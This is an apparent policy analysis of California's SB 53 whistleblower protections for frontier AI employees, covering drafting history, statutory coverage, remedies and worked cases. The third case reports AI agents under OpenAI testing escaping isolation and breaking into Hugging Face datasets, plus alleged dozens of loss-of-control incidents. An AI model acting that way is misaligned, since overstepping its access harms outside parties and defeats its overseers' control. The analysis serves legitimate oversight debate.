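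The sponsors made a stronger claim in a letter that the Senate Rules Committee reprinted, calling the report the foundation for SB 53 while acknowledging that it endorsed no specific legislation. They also wrote that the report "recommends strengthening whistleblower protections" and that the bill "mirrored" this recommendation. But the passage they quoted says only that policymakers "may consider" broader protections. The similarity also doesn't show that the bill's protections came from the report, since a bill can mirror a report that came after it.

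This support probably mattered most with Newsom. He had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and convened the working group, so rejecting something the group had called a key instrument of transparency would have been awkward. Still, nothing in the public record suggests that the whistleblower provision was in danger without the report. The Senate had approved it unanimously, and Newsom had not objected to the earlier bill's whistleblower provision in the published extract from his veto message.

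### How the clause changed during 2025

On 29 September, Newsom signed the version of SB 53 that the legislature had last amended on 5 September. The table compares it with two earlier versions. In all three versions, a risk of more than $1 billion in damage is an alternative to the casualty threshold.

| | 27 February | 8 July | 5 September (as signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected employees | All employees, including corporate officers | All employees | "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
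| Danger test | The developer's activities pose a "critical risk" | The developer's activities pose a "catastrophic risk" | The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Casualty threshold | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Contractors | Protected if they work on assessing, managing or addressing risk | Protected | Not protected |
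| Outside evaluators | No separate rule | Developers may not stop them from reporting | Not protected |

The lower casualty threshold broadened the clause, while most of the other September changes narrowed it. This change is easy to miss among the others, and the Assembly committee did not mention it in its list of amendments.

Bullock and Arnold had proposed the federal standard of a "substantial and specific danger" to the working group as a way to protect more warnings. The legislature used nearly the same words in the new danger test, but as an extra condition. In the July version, an employee had to have grounds to believe that there was a catastrophic risk. From September she also needed grounds to believe that the resulting danger was specific and substantial. Bauer-Kahan quoted the phrase at the hearing as though it had been in the bill from the start, but neither the February nor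 the July version used it.

The definition of catastrophic risk also narrowed. The July version counted deaths or damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the September version requires them to come from a single incident. The July version also included models that could assist in a cyberattack, whereas the September version covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An employee who found that a model was very good at helping human hackers would have had a stronger case under the July version.

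The biggest change was in who the bill protected. The February version covered all employees, but only those contractors whose work involved "assessing, managing, or addressing" risk. In September the legislature dropped contractors and applied nearly the same wording to employees. This removed protection from engineers outside the safety teams, whom the earlier versions had covered.

The protection for contractors had been awkwardly drafted from the start. The February text defined a contractor as a firm and its responsible managing officer, plus any managers whom the Labor Commissioner had found responsible for wilfully breaking the law. This is an odd description of people who need protection, and it's unclear whether it would have covered a freelance tester.

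The July version had a separate rule for outside organisations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, and for their employees. A developer could not use a policy or contract to stop them from warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the rule did not forbid retaliation. A testing firm could have reported a danger without breaching its contract, but the developer might have been free to hire someone else next time. The legislature removed this rule in September too.

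The February text banned internal rules and policies that prevented disclosures. By July the ban also covered contracts, which helped employees, and the enacted version, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, keeps this wording. The change is unlikely to have come from the working group's report, which deliberately left out non-disclosure agreements, but the bill's sponsors had complained about such agreements in April.

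The final clause also covers more companies than the committee had planned in July. The committee's amendments would have limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, but the final ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Wiener said at the September hearing that the whistleblower protections also applied to smaller models. The enacted definition of catastrophic risk in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) supports his statement, because it refers to a frontier developer's foundation models, not only its frontier models.

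### Why contractors lost protection

The Assembly committee wrote that the September changes narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and listed the removal of contractors among the results. It did not say who had asked for this.

Wiener told the hearing that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the Governor's administration, before amending the bill. Adam Billen of Encode also said the amendments resulted from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders, and were meant to address good-faith concerns about large developers.

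In *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press, Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm to their business and reputation if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. He defended the compromise, arguing that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that the sponsors took the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously.

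This worry is reasonable, but the earlier versions already addressed part of it. The July rule for outside evaluators covered warnings to the government or the developer, not to newspapers or competitors. Gandhi did not estimate how many unfair reports contractors would make. His argument also applies to employees, who usually know more of a company's secrets than a tester hired for a month.

Wiener later told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption. His spokesman confirmed that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a technology trade group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Neither fact shows that TechNet or Anthropic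 asked him to drop contractors from the bill.

The report does not explain the change either, because the working group left open whether contractors should be covered. The San Francisco Public Press overstated the group's advice when it wrote that the group had recommended covering them. The article also misread the final law as protecting most warnings only after someone has been hurt. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of future harm. The article is more useful on the negotiations than on the law.

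### Who supported and opposed the clause

Few of the organisations that took a position on SB 53 said much about whistleblowers, so their support or opposition is weak evidence of what they thought of the clause.

The three sponsors supported both. Anthropic also supported the bill and was the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's list of supporters. In its letter, Anthropic listed "clear whistleblower protections" as one of five things the bill would provide, and described the grounds for reporting much as they appear in the final text. Most of the letter was about transparency, which Anthropic thought would keep competing companies from cutting back their safety work. Anthropic did not mention contractors in the letter as the committee printed it. At the hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had not taken a position, and Wiener replied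 that he could not speak for them.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which took the position "oppose unless amended", criticized the whistleblower clause most directly. They argued that the clause in the September text created a special rule for one industry, which would cause confusion and set a bad precedent. They also thought that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, especially in research, where experts may disagree about what counts as a risk.

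That objection does not fit well with another part of their letter. They cited federal statutes that they said protect reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety" to show that existing law was good enough. If that standard works well elsewhere, it is hard to see why nearly the same words would be unworkable for AI. Their argument about research is stronger, because a new model has a shorter safety record than most products that regulators handle.

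The rest of their letter covered other matters, including penalties, trade secrets and the way the bill singled out large companies. On the last point, they quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on developer size. Both opponents and supporters of the bill could draw arguments from the report.

The Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, opposed the whole bill. In a letter printed by the Senate Rules Committee, the group argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". This was the letter's only mention of whistleblowers, and the complaint was about a definition used throughout the bill. The group also attacked a training-cost threshold that was no longer in the September version, so the letter doesn't show whether the later amendments satisfied it. The Silicon Valley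 Leadership Group was also opposed, but neither the Assembly committee nor the Senate Rules Committee printed its reasons, so its opposition is not evidence of a view on the whistleblower clause.

Some supporters of the bill were unhappy with the changes to the clause. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower coverage was "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said her group had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections. The committee still listed both organisations as supporters in September, but warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

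The California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025) records votes of 11–1 in committee on 29 August and 12–1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, according to LegiScan. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis from that evening gives the vote as 45–7, but was written before the roll call was available. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 on 13 September.

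No senator voted against SB 53 in May, when the bill protected contractors as well as employees. By September, its whistleblower clause covered fewer people, but the bill had added duties for developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Those duties are a more likely reason for the eight votes against the bill than the whistleblower clause.

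## Whom and what does SB 53 protect?

SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026 as sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They apply to every frontier developer, though some of the duties fall only on large ones. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are "covered employees", and they are protected when they report some dangers that break no law. Other employees are protected only when they report violations, under section 1102.5.

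In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. The count depends on what outsiders know about each company's training runs, and it has probably grown since.

### The two tiers

The main section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for a report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, in Chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code.

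Employees outside this group keep their rights under section 1102.5, which protects reports of any violation of state law. SB 53 confirms that these rights cover reports of violations of its own transparency and whistleblower rules. A recruiter could therefore report that her company had never set up the internal channel that SB 53 requires, even though the statute gives her no right to use that channel.

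The right to report violations covers more than it did before 2026, because the California Legislature gave developers many new duties. A large developer breaks the law if it publishes no frontier AI framework, fails to follow the one it has, or materially changes it without publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

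The Institute for Law & AI considers this the law's major success. For the first time, a statute protects any employee who knows that her company's published account of its safety work is false and tells the authorities.

The table compares the two sections. For section 1102.5 it follows the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Covered employees | All employees |
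| Subject of the report | Danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | Violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule |
| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Recipients outside the company | Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry |
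| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over her, or a covered employee with authority to deal with the problem | A person with authority over her, or any employee with authority to deal with the problem |
| Exception for trade secrets | No | Yes |
| Retaliation because the employer expects a report | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Retaliation against a relative | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
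| Civil penalty | None of its own | Up to $10,000 per employee for each violation |

The older section, 1102.5, is stronger in several respects. For example, it protects an employee who is dismissed because her manager suspects she is about to report a violation. Section 1107.1 forbids retaliation "for disclosing" information, so it might not protect a covered employee who is dismissed before she can warn the Attorney General of a danger that breaks no law.

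On trade secrets, the newer section is better for the employee, because it has no exception like the one in section 1102.5.

### Two sets of definitions

The legislature defined SB 53's main terms twice, in section 1107 of the Labor Code for whistleblowers and in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code for developers' other duties. Both sections set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

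The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A risk does not qualify if it comes from information that people can already find in much the same form without a foundation model, if it comes from lawful activity of the federal government, or if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

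The Business and Professions Code covers frontier models, while the Labor Code covers foundation models of any size. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore warn about a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company would not have to publish a transparency report on that model or tell the state about an incident involving it.

The Business and Professions Code and the Labor Code also define critical safety incidents differently. Both definitions include loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Both also include unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which anyone would need to copy it. The Business and Professions Code counts such access only if it leads to death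 or bodily injury, while the Labor Code also counts it if it leads to property damage or loss.

This second difference affects which employees are covered, because that definition depends on the Labor Code's list of incidents. An engineer who guards model weights against theft is responsible for a risk of property loss, so she has a good argument that the law covers her. But if someone stole the weights and nobody was hurt, her company might not have to report the theft to the state.

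### Where a report can go

Covered employees can report to internal or external recipients and do not have to go to the company first. They can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

Some of the permitted recipients are hard to identify. Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), found it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first doubt makes little practical difference, since the United States Attorney General is a federal authority in any case. The second is more serious, and the Institute for Law & AI shares it. An employee who wrote to her senator about a danger that broke no law could find out only in court whether the senator was a permitted recipient.

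The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list for danger reports, so section 1107.1 would not protect a covered employee who told it about a danger that breaks no law. Companies must nevertheless report critical safety incidents to the office, and any member of the public may do so. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported a violation there, since it covers reports to any government agency. The Attorney General may pass covered employees' reports on to other state agencies, the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests.

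When an employee reports a problem to a colleague who is not their superior, SB 53 protects the report only if that colleague is also a covered employee and has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A member of the human resources department who investigates complaints may well not be a covered employee, so it would be safer to tell a manager as well.

### Contracts, notices and the anonymous channel

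A frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report under section 1107.1. Since the ban includes enforcement, it should apply to agreements that employees signed before 2026. A separate clause forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from reporting violations under section 1102.5. That clause bans only "entering into" the contract, so a company might still try to rely on an old one.

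The ban would have changed little about the exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024. Those agreements already allowed reports to government agencies, and SB 53 does not forbid contracts that prohibit public criticism. It is also doubtful that someone who has resigned still counts as an employee responsible for managing risk.

Every frontier developer must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can display the notice in the workplace, give new staff an equivalent and periodically send one to remote workers. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that she acknowledges it. Because the company has to decide whom to send written notices to, an engineer who receives one has good evidence that her employer regarded her as covered. The legislature may not have intended this benefit, which a workplace poster doesn't provide.

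Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The employee need only believe in good faith that her information indicates a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the transparency rules. The company must update her every month. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused of wrongdoing.

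The quarterly reports could matter a great deal, because a board that receives them cannot easily claim later that managers withheld the information. But the word "reasonable" leaves companies a lot of discretion over how to run the channel. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company could put it in the hands of an executive who might be the subject of a report, or of the company's own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company. The statute also does not expressly forbid the company to try to find out who sent a report, and the sender may be easy to identify if only a dozen people could have seen a particular test result.

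Only covered employees have a statutory right to use the channel, and the company might not let others use it. The institute thinks that other employees who did use it to report violations would most likely be protected, because section 1102.5 protects reports to people with authority to investigate, and the people who run the channel have that authority.

### What an employee can recover

SB 53 sets the same burden of proof as California's general whistleblower law. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action even without the report.

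While her case is pending, she can ask a court for an injunction, such as an order that the company take her back. The court must grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding whether temporary relief is just, it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal, though the company can still discipline her for unrelated misconduct. This may be the most valuable remedy in SB 53. Teresa Chambers, the police chief dismissed after warning that the parks were unsafe, waited more than six years for her dismissal to be reversed. An engineer's knowledge would be badly out of date after that long away from frontier AI.

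If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees. The statute does not require it to.

Luskin criticised the legislature for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, which she described as typical in whistleblower law. She expected the omission to cause further litigation over what employees can claim. However, SB 53's remedies add to those under other state laws. Luskin noted that California courts already allow employees to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but she was unsure whether SB 53's wording about other laws included these judge-made claims. An employee can probably bring such a claim alongside one under SB 53, because the law's closing provisions preserve all existing rights and remedies.

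She also noted that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, under which employees take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Section 432.6 of the Labor Code forbids employers to make giving up the right to go to court a condition of employment. But a court has barred the Labor Commissioner from enforcing that rule against arbitration agreements that fall under federal arbitration law, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

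The $10,000 civil penalty is less certain than many accounts of SB 53 suggest. Section 1102.5 imposes it for a violation "of this section", and section 1107.1 has no penalty of its own, although the Institute for Law & AI treats the penalty as applying to the new whistleblower rules. An employee punished for reporting a violation of the law can claim the penalty under section 1102.5, but one punished for reporting a danger that breaks no law has no such direct route.

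A covered employee could argue that section 98.6 of the Labor Code protects her indirectly, because the right to report a danger is now in that code. The department's list, dated June 2026, describes section 98.6 as protecting employees who exercise any right under the code, with a penalty of up to $10,000 and a presumption of retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days. The list does not mention section 1107.1 among the laws that the Labor Commissioner enforces, but it may just be out of date, since SB 53 itself refers to administrative proceedings and citations.

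Either way, the amount is far smaller than the penalty of up to $1 million that a large frontier developer risks for each breach of its own framework. Only the Attorney General can seek that penalty, and it does not apply to retaliation. The main deterrent against retaliation is still the employee's own lawsuit, since an engineer with valuable equity may have a large claim for damages.

### First case: a release against the company's own protocol

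This case and the two after it apply the text to facts and are not court rulings. The first uses the working group's example of risky conduct that broke no law, in which a company releases a model without following the protocol in its safety policy.

Suppose a large frontier developer has published a framework that requires two rounds of biological testing before any release. It then releases a new frontier model after one round. An engineer on the product team, who has no safety duties, sees the test log and reports the release to the Attorney General.

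The law now protects her. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so the release violated state law, and any employee can report it under section 1102.5. A member of the safety team could make the same report under section 1107.1. Neither has to show that the model was dangerous. If they were mistaken about the second round of tests, they would still be protected as long as they had reasonable grounds for their belief.

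If the company has revenue of $500 million or less, it has no duty to publish a framework, so breaking a voluntary policy is not in itself a violation. The engineer would need to point to something else, such as a public statement that the company always completes both rounds. That could be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits for frontier developers of every size.

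Large developers can also avoid a clear breach. They might put the protocol in an internal manual instead of the published framework, or promise only "appropriate" testing in the framework. The company could also have changed the framework shortly before the release. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so in the meantime an employee might compare the release with a version no longer in force. If the company had told staff nothing about the change, she would probably still have reasonable cause, even though the violation she reported had not happened.

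### Second case: a lawful danger to 40 people

A covered employee finds that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon. Her team estimates that an attack could kill or seriously injure up to 40 people. The company, which has followed its framework and made no false statements, decides to release the model. She warns the Attorney General, and the company fires her.

SB 53 does not protect her on these facts. The danger is specific, and expert help with a chemical weapon is on the statutory list, but the expected harm falls below the threshold of more than 50 people. Section 1102.5 does not help either, because she has reported no violation. She could try claiming that her dismissal violated public policy, but the company would answer that the legislature had chosen a higher threshold. She would have a much better case under New York's general law or the Illinois Whistleblower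 Act.

A small change in the facts could change the result. The threshold combines deaths and serious injuries, so an attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured another 11 would exceed it. The best estimate can also be below the threshold, because the test is whether there is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties. If the team thought 40 was the most likely number but saw a real chance of 60 or 70, she could reasonably believe that such a risk existed.

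This makes the threshold less rigid than it looks, at least for an employee who knows about it. Reporting only the figure of 40 to the Attorney General would give the company its best argument, so a careful employee would report the whole range that the evidence supports.

### Third case: the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Suppose an OpenAI employee had learned of the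 agents' role a few days before the announcement and told the Attorney General.

The employee's best claim would be under section 1102.5, whatever her job. State and federal laws forbid breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI could say that it never told the agents to do so, and it is far from clear how those laws apply to a company in that position. The employee would not have to settle that question, because she would need only reasonable cause to believe that her information disclosed a violation.

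She might also have known that the testing was less safe than the company claimed. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight. If she had evidence that a statement about managing catastrophic risk was materially false, or that the tests violated OpenAI's published framework, she could have reported a violation of SB 53 itself. The press accounts of Bonta's suit mention only public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, so the case may not address whether OpenAI violated SB 53.

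An employee's report that OpenAI had failed to notify the state of a critical safety incident would have been weaker. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so the only kind of incident that might fit is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The agents bypassed the barriers meant to isolate them, but bypassing a barrier is not always deception. The model's conduct must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Even if the intrusion qualified, the company had 15 days from discovering it to notify the state, so an employee who spoke up within a few days would have done so before the deadline.

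A covered employee could also have reported a danger. An autonomous cyberattack and evading a developer's control are both on the list of catastrophic risks. But access to five datasets is far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so she would have to argue that agents able to do this could soon do much worse, for example to a hospital or a bank. Her argument would be much stronger if the agents were still running, or if she knew they had tried to reach such a target.

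Her protection would depend as much on whom she told as on her evidence. Neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 protects a report to the victim of an attack, so neither would cover a warning to the security staff at Hugging Face, who were the obvious people to tell because they could have acted on it immediately.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If the figures are right, some OpenAI employees probably knew about dozens of undisclosed incidents. Few of those incidents are likely to have met the 50-person threshold, so the employees' protection would have depended mainly on whether each incident involved a violation of law.

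### Who counts as a covered employee?

Most objections to the law concern its scope. *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026) reported that internet freedom advocates believed legislators had weakened the law until it no longer effectively protected whistleblowers at AI companies. That goes too far, since the first case shows a useful right that did not exist in 2025. The objections to the rules on lawful dangers are stronger.

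According to the Institute for Law & AI, "covered employee" could be read to include a large share of a company's staff, such as everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute expects that most people whose work relates to safety are covered, but thinks a court may have to decide.

There are good arguments for reading SB 53's coverage of employees broadly and for reading it narrowly. The act requires courts to construe it liberally, and the Labor Code's wider definition of a critical safety incident also supports a broad reading. However, earlier versions of the bill covered all employees, so a company could argue that the legislature must have meant to leave many of them out.

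The limit should produce better-informed reports, but an employee has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled on whether she is covered. Companies could remove much of this uncertainty by telling each employee in writing whether they consider her covered.

The list of critical safety incidents determines whose job is covered, and an employee can report a danger before any incident occurs. Luskin made the definition sound harsher than it is when she objected that a concern should not have to result in such dramatic events to be worth reporting. The statute also requires only reasonable cause to believe that the risk is foreseeable and material, although Luskin wrote that whistleblowers would have to show that it was.

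### Contractors and former employees

SB 53 does not define "employee". A notice from California State University, San Bernardino, quotes the definition that accompanies section 1102.5, which is any person employed by an employer. That definition does not help a freelance tester who works for a developer under a short contract.

The companies' worry about trade secrets is a weak reason to deny contractors whistleblower protection. A developer chooses to show contractors its model, and if the law protected them, the developer could still require them to keep its secrets from everyone except the authorities.

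The state may soon change this. In November 2026, a panel of experts that Newsom convened recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wanted developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would let employees in the third case report a missed deadline much sooner. The recommendations have no legal force. Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

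### The thresholds

The 50-person threshold keeps SB 53 focused on catastrophes and gives the Attorney General a reason to set aside minor complaints about a company's products. It does not apply to employees who report violations, so it affects only warnings about dangerous but lawful activity.

The weakness of SB 53's protection is clearest when compared with its definition of a covered employee. A covered employee's job may include preventing a loss of control that could injure a single person, because that would be a critical safety incident. But if her managers ignore that risk without breaking any rule, the law protects her for reporting the danger only if it could hurt more than 50 people. The legislature chose to cover these employees because they know about such incidents, but the law doesn't protect most of their warnings about them.

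The single-incident requirement causes a similar problem. A cyberattack that might kill 60 people would qualify, but a flaw that might kill one person in each of 300 towns might not. A court could treat the flaw as one incident, though this would stretch the word. A more natural defense of the requirement is that existing product safety laws deal better with scattered harm from some products, but this works only if such a law covers the model in question.

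The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, even an attack on a city's water supply. Luskin criticised the exclusion of lawful federal activity. She pointed to the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people and seriously harmed the health of others. Legislators may have left such activity out because a state has little power to stop a federal programme. But a warning to a federal authority could still be useful, and SB 53 would not protect an employee who gave one.

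### Going public

Neither section protects an employee who takes her concerns to a journalist or publishes them herself, even if the danger is imminent and the authorities have done nothing. This helps keep dangerous technical details from becoming public.

But the limit works only if officials can act on a report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If an employee reports a lawful danger, the only outsiders the law allows them to tell may therefore have no power to stop it. The experts' recommendations, as CalMatters listed them, do not include protection for going public.

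### Good faith for the channel, reasonable cause for protection

Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected by the ban on retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI criticised this mismatch, yet it also wrote in the same analysis that SB 53 "clearly prohibits retaliation" against those who qualify to use the channel. The text of SB 53 supports the criticism but not the quoted claim, because the subdivision that creates the channel does not itself ban retaliation.

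Legislators may have wanted a low standard for raising a concern and a higher one for suing over it. But an internal channel should attract employees with early, uncertain worries. One who has read the statute closely may wait until her evidence is stronger, and by then the company may have released the model.

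## Can employees use these protections in practice?

SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026, but the first official figures on their use are not due until January 2027. Until then, most of the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. The suit gives some idea of what the Attorney General can do with information about a dangerous company and how hard it is for him to get that information.

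### Finding out what the law covers

An employee will probably first hear of her rights from her employer, because developers must notify covered employees. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, advises them to identify covered employees and send them the notices, so a company's lawyers are the first to decide who is covered. An engineer they leave off the list might never learn that she can report a danger that breaks no law, even if a court would later find that her job qualified.

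An employee who looks up the law herself may find bad advice. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) stated that the state's Office of Emergency Services would create a system for whistleblowers. A covered employee who relied on this summary could send that office a well-founded warning about a danger that broke no law, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if her company fired her for it.

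Lawyers disagree about what a successful whistleblower could win. Regulatory Oversight described the relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, whereas the Institute for Law & AI expects damages as well. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) states that "employees" are protected when they report catastrophic risks, but the statute protects only covered employees who do so. An employee would benefit from getting their own legal advice before reporting anything.

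Another limit is that the Labor Code governs only employees whose contracts are under California law, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. A Google DeepMind researcher in London would normally have to rely on British law, even if she worked on the same model as a colleague in California.

### Reporting inside the company

Only large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal channel. In January 2026, the institute could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, so Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may not have been required to run one at that time.

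According to SB 53's sponsors, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already had internal processes for raising concerns before the law passed. OpenAI and Anthropic had also dropped non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements.

Not having a non-disparagement clause mostly helps an employee who wants to criticise her company in general terms, but it does not allow her to publish confidential test results. A company can also change its policy much more easily than the legislature can change a statute, so she should keep a copy of the version in force when she reported.

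Even an employee with a good reporting channel may not know whether there is anything to report. She might see a critical safety incident, for example, and never hear whether her managers notified the Office of Emergency Services, as the law requires. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have notified the state, since an employee who reasonably believes they have not can go to the Attorney General. This could happen quickly, because a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

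### Staying anonymous

Managers may be able to guess who sent an anonymous internal report. The institute points out that guessing becomes easier if the company opens the reporting channel only to covered employees, because fewer people could have written the report. Opening it to all staff would make covered employees harder to identify and would probably cost little.

The institute wrote that the channels for reporting to the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality. Luskin found that SB 53 mentions a covered employee's confidentiality only where it restricts what the Attorney General may put in his annual summary.

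These criticisms are fair, but the hotline's confidentiality rule and the public records exemption for covered employees' reports help somewhat. According to the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially through the office's portal. However, SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to remove a covered employee's name before passing their report to another agency.

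If an employee confides in an advocacy group, the company may later subpoena those communications. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. Calvin said the company had demanded his communications about the bill with California lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which had raised concerns about OpenAI's restructuring, said his group had received a nearly identical demand that also covered its contacts with journalists.

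Calvin called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Whichever account is right, a company in litigation can try to obtain messages that an insider thought were private, though the law protects her conversations with her own lawyer much better.

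### Can the Attorney General understand a report?

A warning about a model's biological abilities is of little use to an office where nobody can evaluate it. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reported from the same interview that the program was meant to strengthen the office's own expertise.

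Bonta's examples then were chatbots that harm minors and the sexualised images that xAI's Grok produced. Those cases need different skills from judging whether a model could help someone make a virus. By the end of September he was also talking about catastrophic risk, and he called AI safety "a top priority for our office" in an interview for TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*.

The state has to compete with AI companies for people who understand these subjects. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists where its contributors now work. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the guide, has gone to OpenAI. These three moves are only weak evidence about the wider labour market.

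Singer and colleagues count how to triage information about AI incidents among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. If officials put an employee's warning about a dangerous model in the same queue as complaints about chatbots, the company might release the model before anyone with technical expertise has read the warning.

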